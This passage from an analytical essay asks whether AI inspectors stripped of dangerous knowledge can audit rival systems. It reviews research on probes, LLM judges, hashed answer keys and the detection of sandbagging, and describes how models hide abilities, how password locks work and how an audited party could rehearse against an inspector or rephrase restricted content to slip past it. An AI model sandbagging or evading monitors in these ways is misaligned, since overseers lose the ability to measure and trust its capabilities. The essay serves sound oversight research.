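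The distinction tested is also very coarse. A person with no medical training could sort most of those papers by looking for words about brains and infections. An inspector might have to tell harmless vaccine research from similar research that breaks the rules, and the two could share nearly all their vocabulary. A model that struggles to separate neurology from infectious disease seems unlikely to manage this, at least without help.

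Some of the filtered models' answers suggest that recognizing a topic is of little use by itself. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the token-removal model stayed on the topic of lungs and health, but its advice was nonsense. It recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lungs out of sunlight.

The test of the two fields has a serious limitation, though, because Rathi and Radford ran it only on models of 61 million parameters, the smallest in their main series and tiny by current standards. The gap in recognizing medicine closed with scale, so the gap between fields might close too. A larger model has learned more about neighbouring subjects, and it might use general biology or the style of the statistics to tell the fields apart. But filtering removed medical knowledge more effectively in larger models, which might widen the gap. Repeating the test at 1.8 billion parameters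 would cost little, and we would learn more about restricted inspectors from it than from most of the experiments described here.

The document-filtered model separated the two fields better than the token-filtered ones did, and it had also kept more medical knowledge. This fits the idea that a model loses knowledge of a topic and the ability to make distinctions within it together, so it supports the worry that safer removal makes a worse inspector. But this is one comparison on very small models, and the filters also differ in other ways, such as the gaps that token removal leaves in sentences.

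### Models of proteins and genomes

Some of the best evidence on finer distinctions comes from models trained on biological sequences instead of words. Their developers sometimes leave viruses out of the training data as a safety measure, which is a real case of filtering a dangerous subject.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter protein models trained with and without viral data. It uses Spearman correlation to measure how well each model's predictions match the ranking of laboratory assay results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On assays of viral proteins, the filtered model scored 0.116 lower than the unfiltered one. This test is more relevant to an inspector than telling viral proteins from other proteins, because ranking viral proteins requires making distinctions within the removed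 subject.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models on a mixture of viral and non-viral assays. On viral assays held back from this training, the filtered model was still 0.063 behind, so the viral examples had closed a bit less than half of the gap. The remaining gap is uncertain because, although its 95% confidence interval (0.033 to 0.097) excludes zero, it is not significant under a stricter test that corrects for multiple comparisons (p = 0.12). On non-viral assays the gap was only 0.010. When the researchers instead trained the filtered model on the withheld viral sequences, it became practically indistinguishable from the unfiltered model. Doing this to an inspector would restore its judgement but also undo the removal.

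The filtered protein model lost only part of its ability to rank viral proteins, a milder result than the one for the two medical fields. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as other proteins, so a model can learn something about them from the others. It is hard to say whether dangerous subjects expressed in language overlap as much with permitted ones, and the overlap probably varies by subject.

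Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, would be a good place to test topic recognition. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) explains that Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Evo 2 without changing the model. They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

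A linear probe reached 0.888 for antibiotic resistance, and a slightly more complex one reached 0.977. Bacterial virulence was harder to detect, at 0.833. Simple probes can therefore find security-relevant features that nobody trained Evo 2 to report. But Evo 2's developers did not exclude bacteria from its training data as they did the viruses, so these results can't show whether Evo 2 recognizes the viruses it never saw.

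### Who teaches the probe

The probes on filtered models got information about the removed subject from their training labels. Rathi and Radford trained each probe on about two million labelled tokens, and the labels came indirectly from a model with medical knowledge. The refusal experiments also used labelled health questions. So the results show that a model without medical knowledge can support a medical detector once someone with that knowledge supplies examples, but not that the model would flag medical content on its own.

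To fit a probe for a joint inspector, the parties would need labeled dangerous text, which is much of what they were trying to keep out of the inspector. They could limit the exposure by fitting the probe in a secure place, then destroying the texts and keeping only the probe. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, whose layers are 2,048 numbers wide, the probe would be 2,048 weights and an offset, far too few numbers to hold the texts. But a party with copies of the probe and the model could rewrite a document until the probe no longer flagged it, and the probe could not adapt.

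Fewer examples would reduce the risk, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that probes may not need many. However, its experiments separate a probe's ability to detect a concept from the model's own knowledge. For spam detection, the researchers first asked the model whether a message was spam, to check whether it could already tell. In another task, they kept only the questions the model had first answered correctly. This is a sensible way to study probes, but it leaves out the case of a restricted inspector, which would often be unable to answer correctly. Even if a handful of examples is enough to locate a concept the model already has, it may be far too few to replace a missing one.

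Probes have trouble with fine distinctions even in models with nothing removed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studies probes that detect harmful requests in four families of ordinary models. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly did better than a method based on the words alone. On an independent set of prompts, much of this advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not transfer to another.

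The inspector makes this mistake when it flags the alarming but wrong advice about protamine and passes the dull but correct advice about clotting tests. A restricted inspector would presumably make it at least as often. Thresholds may be a bigger problem for an inspector than for an ordinary safety filter, because the parties would have to set the threshold before seeing the rival's records and could not easily recalibrate it on those records.

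### Unfamiliarity as a warning sign

If filtered models recognize a removed subject by its strangeness, an inspector might not need to see labelled examples of dangerous text. One measure of strangeness is a language model's surprise at each token, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gave the token probability p before reading it. A token with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries 10. The parties could measure the average surprise on ordinary documents, set a limit somewhat above it, and have the inspector report any passage that exceeded the limit.

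Rathi and Radford's results make this idea plausible, but they did not test it. Their probes had labels for both classes, and the non-medical text came from academic papers and educational web pages, which the models had mostly been free to learn from. The probes were therefore never tested on distinguishing medicine from another subject that was equally new to the model. An inspector would meet plenty of unfamiliar but harmless text. A rival laboratory's files could contain a private programming language, internal jargon or compressed data. To tell whether text is unfamiliar because the developers removed its subject or for some other reason, the inspector seems to need labelled examples again, or a human expert to look at whatever it flags.

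Restricted text can also fail to produce surprise. Filters make mistakes, so some of this text gets into the training data and becomes a little familiar. Even with a perfect filter, an audited party could describe a restricted subject in ordinary words. For example, "stop the warfarin" might be unfamiliar to a model whose training data never mentioned the drug, but someone could reword it as "stop the pills that thin his blood." Recognizing the reworded advice is much more like recognizing toxicity, because every word is familiar and only the combination is new.

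A party could go further and train its system to use a code in which, for example, gardening terms stand for medical ones. An inspector with full medical knowledge might notice that the gardening advice made no sense and work out what it meant. A restricted inspector could perhaps notice that the advice was odd, but it would have no medical knowledge to match it against. The experiments on filtered models are a poor guide to how often such tricks would work, because they used published papers and sincere health questions, whose writers had no reason to hide their subject.

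## Can an inspector grade answers it could not have given?

Grading test answers should suit a restricted inspector better than searching a rival's files. The parties choose the questions, so experts can prepare an answer key for the inspector beforehand. With a key, even a grader that doesn't know the subject does well on questions with one short answer. It does worse on long, open-ended answers, which would reveal more about a dangerous ability. Without a key, AI models are unreliable at grading answers to questions they could not have answered themselves.

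### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Finding a route that visits each of 30 towns once and returns to the start may take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it on a map. To check a formal proof, one only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, and to check code that has tests, one can run them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can also accurately verify correct responses that it has almost no chance of producing.

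This helps with computer security, where an inspector might find dangerous text hard to recognize. If the test is to read a file on a locked practice machine, the inspector only has to compare the system's answer with what the parties wrote in the file. An open-ended laboratory plan can't be checked this way. It may fail because of one wrong temperature, and unless someone runs the experiment, only a person who knows the field would notice.

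Factual questions fall in between. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

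Commercial models are also better at confirming facts than producing them. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. With too little data, though, models could neither produce nor confirm a fact, and an inspector trained on well-filtered data would presumably have the same limitation.

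Developers who want the seemingly ideal restricted inspector, a model that can confirm answers it can't produce, would have trouble knowing when to stop training. Davidson and colleagues found that the training loss didn't show when the gap between the two abilities opened or closed. Sharing such a model would also carry some risk, because a thief could show it candidate answers one at a time and keep those it accepted. At GPT 5.4's rates, a list of 100 candidates with one right answer would shrink to about 13, because the model would accept 12% of the 99 wrong answers (about 12) and have an 80% chance of accepting the right one.

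### Grading without a key

Researchers call a language model that grades text a judge. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with those of human annotators, separating questions the judge could answer from those it couldn't. Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed well with the annotators only on questions the judges could answer themselves. This is a serious problem for a restricted inspector, because its developers have tried to make it unable to answer questions on the removed subject.

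Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges without reference answers in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. The judges were fairly reliable on overt harm such as violence, but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where bad advice need not contain any alarming words.

Judges can also mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. The paper tested several judging prompts with GPT-4o, a model now well out of date. Even when one prompt explicitly told GPT-4o to treat empty promises of help as safe, it gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. In one case, the request was for ways to steal a neighbour's puppy. A response that described several methods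 scored 0.667, while one that promised a step-by-step guide and then stopped scored 1.

A much cruder method, which counts how many of the words in a reference answer also appear in the response, did better. Its best version scored 0.823 at ranking harmful responses above the rest, compared with 0.750 for the best GPT-4o prompt. Word counting would be easy to fool, so this mostly shows how much a reference answer helps. The useless responses were also very simple and only made empty promises or repeated the request. Newer models may well recognize those as useless, but the experiment doesn't test whether a grader can catch errors that only an expert would notice.

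More technical answers are also hard to grade. In *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own answers and passed 8 of the 28 that human experts had marked wrong. Some smaller models padded their answers with relevant-sounding jargon, which a grader who doesn't know the subject would find hard to tell from understanding.

Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialized model made when grading answers to health questions. Three language models repeated the error in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. Inspectors that all lacked knowledge of the same subject would probably share even more of their mistakes.

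### What a key changes

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to grade. The answer key to WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge used in the unlearning experiments, is a list of letters, so a spreadsheet could grade it. But a system can choose the right option without being able to plan or carry out a project. It can also beat chance on WMDP's biology questions by always choosing the longest option.

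Newer tests are harder to pass by guessing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a virology test in which each question has four to ten statements and the system must mark exactly the right ones. If any combination can be correct, a random guess succeeds once in 16 tries (2⁴) with four statements and once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) with ten. An inspector still needs only a letter key to grade the answers. But according to the report, the test measures practical virology knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

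With short written answers, the grader has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing, but it still needs little knowledge of the subject. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with the correct answer in its prompt agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of factual answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared giving a judge the reference answer with giving it background knowledge. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers passed and the share of wrong answers caught, so guessing gives 0.5. On 500 pairs of answers, the judge scored 0.645 with neither aid, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge in its prompt, and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. Part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats it.

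An answer key also helped people without specialist training. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents. Their grades agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers report that the grading needed no specialized legal expertise.

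An AI judge agreed with the human grades on 88.3% of answers. On another 10.8% it was too strict, marking answers wrong that people had marked correct, and on the remaining 0.9% it was too lenient. Such strictness may be tolerable in an exam, but in an inspection, where correct answers are evidence of a dangerous ability, it can hide that ability. People marked 72.0% of the answers correct and the judge only 62.1%, so with a limit of 70%, the judge would have cleared a system that exceeded it.

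Long answers need a rubric, a list of things to look for with points attached. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, scores each answer as

score = 100 × (points awarded − points deducted) / (maximum possible points)

A rubric for the warfarin question could award 4 points for recommending a clotting test shortly beforehand, 4 for continuing the drug if the result is in range, and 2 for controlling bleeding at the site, and deduct 5 for recommending protamine. The specialist's reply would score 100%, the referral to the dentist 0%, and the alarming reply −50%. An inspector that knew nothing about blood thinners could rank all three correctly because the experts who wrote the rubric anticipated the mistake.

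Rubrics also make judges more consistent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) asked models how serious it would be to leave certain details out of a medical note. Two models without a rubric barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.177. Two models with a written rubric reached 0.662, although they were a different pair and rated different details.

Writing a good rubric takes a lot of expert work. *ScienceArena* (2026) built a judge for physics and chemistry olympiad questions, and its grades came close to medalists' grades only after the researchers added the experts' reasons, separate scores for each part, and rules for known pitfalls, such as chemistry answers that only look alike. The researchers consider the judge a substitute for medalists only when the official solution and rubric are available.

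### What a key cannot cover

An answer key written around known methods may give no credit for a new one. If the warfarin rubric awarded its bleeding points only for stitches and packing, a reply that recommended a tranexamic acid mouthwash would lose them, although dentists use that too. *GPBam* (2026), a test built from German public law exams, notes that adequate answers can differ greatly in wording, so similarity to one model solution can't measure their quality. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference answer helps when it is the only acceptable one and does harm when it is one of many. When the judge graded summaries, having a reference led it to flag more correct sentences as errors, though this depended on the scoring method. This could be the most serious kind of miss for an inspector, because a system that had found a new route to a dangerous result would score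 badly on a rubric written for the old ones.

A grader can also accept answers that are fluent but wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded exam papers that AI models had written for a Polish legal qualification. Although it had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave higher marks than the examiners and missed many of the weaknesses they found. It gave Claude's paper 90 points and a paper by Bielik, a Polish model, 85, though the examiners considered Bielik's much worse. The test covered only a handful of papers and used an old model as the judge, but it shows that a grader can have the correct analysis and still miss where an answer departs from it.

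Experts don't always agree on how much a gap matters either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive legal provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points, and three AI judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. Averaging such marks would be a bad way to assess a dangerous plan, because one missing step may decide whether the plan works.

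AI judges are especially poor at noticing what is missing. Fox and colleagues gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and two versions of the notes, one of them flawed. When the flaw was something added or altered, the judges gave the flawed version the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

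Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the notes for each one helped more than rewording the prompt or taking votes, which made little difference. But the more sensitive of two such listing methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, at a false alarm rate of 6.2%. This favours rubrics that list each necessary step separately, but the experts still have to know which steps are necessary.

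A judge may also disregard the answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct references with different ones and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with their existing knowledge. A restricted inspector might do better here, since it would have less knowledge of the subject that could conflict with the reference.

The parties could catch some bad grading before an inspection by using a test from *GPBam*, which submits three extra answers for each case: the model solution, the model solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gave high marks to the second or third would be responding to fluency, and the parties should not use it as an inspector.

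### Hashmarks: a key that nobody can read

A readable answer key to a test on weapons would be dangerous, because the questions and answers together would amount to a handbook. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with each answer replaced by a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the answer that nobody can practically turn back into readable text. Websites store passwords as hashes so they can check them without keeping readable copies.

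The protocol has four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes each answer together with its question, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer those they can, hash their answers in the same way, and return them.
3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, and those on which the experts' hashes disagree.
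4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes.

If q is the question, a* the experts' answer and H the hash function, the key contains only H(q, a*). A grader accepts an answer a when H(q, a) = H(q, a*). Neither the auditor nor the grader needs to know a*, and an inspector holding the key would learn an answer only when the audited system gave it. Hashing the question along with the answer stops an attacker from using one table of hashed answers against every question.

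The match has to be exact. "Warfarin" and "warfarin sodium" produce unrelated hashes, so a nearly right answer is indistinguishable from nonsense. Bricman therefore limits the method to questions with one short, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, which means it can't grade a laboratory plan.

An attacker can also guess the answers. The hash of a yes-or-no answer can be cracked in two guesses at most, so answers need to be hard to guess as well as short. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. Trying a list of 100,000 chemical names would then take about 69 days. With 1,000 cores, however, it would take 100 minutes, and a language model could shorten the search further by putting the likeliest names first. Bricman aims only to make guessing harder than other ways of getting the knowledge,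 which might deter an amateur but probably not a state.

The questions remain readable and could draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman considers adding less sensitive questions as decoys, but they would make the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions mattered, a system could score 90% while missing all of those. Hashing also can't show whether a system tried its best, so a system that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, gets the same low score as one that knows nothing.

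### Who writes the key

Hashmarks works less well between rivals than among colleagues. If the experts come from both sides, the auditor keeps only the questions both sides can answer and discards those where one side knows more. If one side writes the questions alone, the other can't tell whether the hashed answers are correct, because the hashes of right and wrong answers look alike. A state could protect its own systems by submitting wrong answers that no competent system would match.

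An answer key written by honest experts can still contain mistakes. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written medical notes that researchers use as references. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and the notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Fox and colleagues found these by comparing the notes with the transcripts, but few people would have clearance to check a secret answer key on weapons.

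*Double Blind Evals* (2026) offers an alternative to hashing. The evaluator's questions and the developer's model go into sealed hardware that both sides verify remotely. Only overall scores come out, and the operators then shut the environment down. The answer key can be readable inside the hardware, so this arrangement could handle rubrics and long answers. But the developer never sees the questions and has to trust that they are fair. In either scheme, the people who write the key have the knowledge the inspector lacks, and both parties have to trust them.

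## Can it draw out an ability that the audited party wants to hide?

An inspector can use an answer key to score a system's answers, but not to tell how hard the system tried. To find a hidden ability, the inspector has to draw it out, and the most reliable method in published experiments is to train the audited system on one or two correct answers. A restricted inspector could run that training but could not write the answers. Someone who has the missing knowledge would have to supply them, which is impossible for a danger that no one has thought of.

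### Why a low score proves little

It is easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't, because however many prompts have failed, the next one might succeed. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability, brings it out. For example, the prompt may ask for a translation in the manner of a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. If an auditor doesn't know which prompt works, the capability is hidden from that auditor.

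*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities means little without a description of how the testers tried to elicit them. It cites work on multi-step tasks by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. On some of these tasks, changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version.

In the warfarin example, the inspector first has to know that a tooth extraction is a revealing case to ask about. Suppose the system keeps referring patients back to the dentist, but then mentions that a clotting test might be useful, without saying when or why. A specialist would recognize that answer as half right and press further, while an inspector that knows nothing about blood thinners might treat it as another evasion. If questions alone don't work, the inspector needs correct answers to train a copy of the system on.

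An inspector can detect one kind of sandbagging with only an answer key. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use on people suspected of faking an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who is guessing should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 10 would be strong evidence that the person knew the right answers and was avoiding them. But small language models told to underperform mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct option. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), looks for that preference. It acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of a model that doesn't know the answers.

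### What one good example can do

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training strong models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the ability without the password. Each model's score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

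They did this for programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, though the error explanations never quite reached the level that the password unlocked. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

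However, the demonstrations had to be good. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their real ability, and adding more demonstrations didn't help. A restricted inspector that wrote its own warfarin examples would probably have the same problem, as would human experts if the audited system knew more than they did.

Training the system on demonstrations from a permitted subject would probably not reveal the hidden ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on several subjects, examples from one often unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But examples from a subject they had never locked did little. A party with one dangerous ability to hide has no reason to hide anything else, so none of the subjects the inspector knows would be locked.

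If nobody can write demonstrations, an inspector can reward good answers instead. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers, a grader picked the best 64, and the researchers trained the model on those. They repeated this cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and explaining errors. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so produced few correct answers to reward.

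The reward method also depends on the grader being right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model trained this way will give the answers the evaluator expects, including the wrong ones. An inspector that rewarded the alarming protamine reply would teach the system to recommend protamine, then record the system as ignorant. A reliable answer key reduces this problem, but keys are least reliable for long, open-ended answers.

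### The auditing game

In laboratory tests of password-locked models, no one is actively working to keep the ability hidden from the auditor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic had a red team prepare five models to fool a blue team, which had to find the ones that were sandbagging. Two of the five were. Of the three honest models, two had harmless quirks meant to look suspicious, and the third was a small model padded to look like a large one.

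In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, identifying one of the two that were sandbagging. It wrongly flagged the three models that were not sandbagging, and judged the other sandbagging model to be the only one fit to deploy.

In the second phase, the auditing team had 80 more hours and could train the models on a few correct demonstrations written by a stronger model. A single demonstration raised its confidence that the sandbagger it had missed was underperforming on purpose from 25% to 96%. The team also dropped one false accusation. But it ran out of time to try a demonstration on the task where the other sandbagger was underperforming, and so reversed its one earlier correct detection. The final tally was two in five. The team's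 members had full knowledge of the subjects and of machine learning, so a restricted inspector would probably not do better with the same tools.

The method did better than the team. Taylor and colleagues confirmed after the game that training on one demonstration from the right task restored the hidden ability of both sandbaggers. But it also improved some honest models. One gained 10 percentage points on a hard science test, which the blue team took as a sign of sandbagging. The second sandbagger gained about 35 points, although it had been hiding only 13, so the training must have taught it something new as well as restoring what it had hidden.

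This makes it hard to prove that a system is sandbagging, but a treaty might not need proof. The parties could agree that no system may exceed a certain score after a standard amount of training on standard demonstrations. The limit would apply whether the system had hidden the ability or learned it from the demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues similarly advise developers to use training to remove possible sandbagging instead of relying on detecting it.

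An inspection of that kind would suit a restricted inspector quite well. Experts would write the demonstration and the answer key, and the inspector would use them to train the model and grade the results without understanding either. However, the audited party would have to let a foreign inspector train a copy of its model, and the inspection would have to include a small amount of dangerous text.

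The success rate warrants caution because both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and every task had a clear correct answer, unlike an open-ended laboratory plan. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that success on a model that is trivial to unlock may show only that the lock was weak. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence of this in tiny models. Those trained from scratch with a password needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked after training, though all of them eventually unlocked.

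### Looking for the lock instead of the knowledge

Perhaps an inspector can find the mechanism that holds an ability back without knowing anything about the ability. The best evidence for this comes from Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They compared a locked model's activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, and found a direction in which the two differed. They then edited the activations at a few layers while the model was running:

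h′ = h − (h·v)v + t·v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the unit-length direction, and t is the value that honest answers have along v. The edit replaces the value of h along v with t and leaves the rest of h unchanged. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden score on multiple-choice questions, about as much as further training did. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough to find the direction.

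The direction carried over between subjects. When the researchers found it with school science questions, the same edit restored about 90% of the score that the model was withholding on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. So a restricted inspector might need examples of honest behaviour but no dangerous text.

Honest behaviour is hard to obtain. The 90% recovery relied on recordings made with the password, and without the password recovery fell to about 28%. A direction found in models told to sandbag recovered almost nothing from models trained to sandbag. On a harder kind of lock, the edit failed altogether. More worryingly, ordinary further training also failed, recovering no more than 19% of the hidden score.

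The transfer from school science also seems to depend on the model sandbagging in school science, because the inspector has no difference to measure in a harmless subject if the model sandbags only on dangerous ones. In the main experiments, Le and colleagues trained each model to underperform on both the subject where they found the direction and the subject where they used it. Taylor and colleagues had a model that underperformed only on hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking score.

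Other methods that need no subject knowledge have similar trouble:

- Probes can flag deception in a model's activations. In the auditing game they picked out one sandbagger and failed on the other, and the harmless quirks set them off. Le and colleagues could detect sandbagging almost perfectly across subjects, but when the sandbagging had a different cause, their detector did no better than guessing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) likewise notes that probes vary from model to model and transfer poorly between types of deception.
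- Adding random noise to a model's weights normally lowers its score, so a rise suggests that the noise has disrupted something holding the score down. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that a single trial exposed models told to sandbag 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and also reported gains on two password-locked models. Later tests on trained sandbaggers were disappointing. Taylor and colleagues saw the best score rise by an average of 9% on tasks with sandbagging and 4% on tasks without it, and Le and colleagues recovered at most 3% of the hidden score.
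- Unsupervised elicitation tries to bring out what a model knows without any outside labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the researchers set a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, and the method did no better than chance. It works only for concepts that already stand out to the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) adds that earlier tests of such methods were probably too optimistic and that, with no correct labels to check against, failures could go unnoticed.

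### An opponent who has seen the inspector

Taylor and colleagues barred the red team in the auditing game from training its models against detectors that read activations, and a referee enforced this. Greenblatt and colleagues also say they did not try to model a developer who works to resist elicitation. A state being inspected by a rival would have no such limits, so the published detection rates are probably higher than inspectors would achieve there.

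The audited party would also know far more about the inspector than the red team did. It knows which subjects the developers removed, and if it has the inspector's weights, it can rehearse the inspection in private until its system passes, and only then submit it. It also controls which models, records and files the inspector sees, and even perfect elicitation can't find an ability in a model that is never submitted for inspection.

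An unrestricted inspector has most of these weaknesses too, but the restriction shows the audited party where to look for them. It also makes them harder to repair, because an inspector can't improvise new questions in a subject it doesn't understand. The best protection is probably to withhold the demonstrations and many of the questions until the audited party has handed over its system and can no longer change it. Even a party that can rehearse against the inspector's weights can't rehearse against examples it has never seen. The inspection would then depend even more on the people who prepare its materials, and less on the inspector.

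### Dangers on nobody's list

Experts can't write demonstrations for a danger they haven't imagined. An inspector with a good grasp of general science might still identify such a danger by reasoning, much as a chemist who had never heard of a particular explosive might work out that it was unstable.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a harmless version of this experiment. They made three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 classic algorithms one at a time, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Each resulting model then got programming problems that called for the algorithm it had unlearned. It could run code and received feedback on its failed attempts.

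Without hints, the three models succeeded in 30%, 7% and 35% of attempts on average. All three failed every attempt at nine of the 20 algorithms, including the six rated most difficult. At least one model recovered each of the other 11, which were all among the 12 rated least difficult. Feedback raised one model's average success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, but the model still recovered the same number of algorithms.

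These figures may overstate the models' ability to reinvent, because unlearning leaves traces and some of the apparent reinvention could be memory. The problems also specified how fast the solution had to be, a strong clue that an inspector searching for an unlisted danger would not have. But the models were small, and a frontier model would presumably reinvent more.

But an inspector that can reason its way to unlisted dangers can probably also reason its way back to the listed ones, which would undo the restriction. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested several unlearning methods, including RMU, and found that removed facts were often easier to recover with questions that required several steps of reasoning than with direct ones, probably because the models could rebuild those facts from related knowledge they still had. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore sets a higher standard for models that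 reason in writing before they answer, requiring that unlearning also prevent them from reconstructing the forgotten information in that reasoning.

An inspector that met this standard would be safer to share but probably worse at finding new dangers. Developers would probably struggle to block the reasoning that leads to known dangers without also blocking much of the reasoning that leads to unknown ones in the same field.

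Teaching an unlearned inspector to draw out hidden abilities could also restore its dangerous knowledge, since even unrelated training can bring unlearned knowledge back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible explanation. If a model represents an erased concept with features that it also uses for other concepts, training on those other concepts can rebuild the erased one. Developers would therefore do better to finish training the inspector to interview before they remove the knowledge, or to filter dangerous material out of its training data from the start.

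### How far outside experts can steer

Asking thousands of times can help a restricted inspector catch a system that occasionally reveals a hidden ability. Supporters of this approach could argue that the inspector doesn't have to map everything the system can do. If the rule forbids specialist-level advice on blood thinners, a few clear and correct plans would establish a violation. But this argument is weak when the system hides the ability consistently. The blue team could not find any suspicious answers from the better of the two sandbaggers, and that model revealed its ability only after further training.

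The other reply is that outside experts could direct the questions. Zhao and colleagues also tested how much guidance an unlearned model needs. A general hint about the approach was safe to give but raised the three averages only slightly, from 30%, 7% and 35% to 39%, 13% and 41%. A step-by-step explanation raised them to 73%, 47% and 73%, but it was the removed knowledge written out in plain language. An inspector might need less guidance, since it only has to ask about the dangerous method, not carry it out. The experts could even write every question themselves, leaving the inspector only to ask them and grade the answers.

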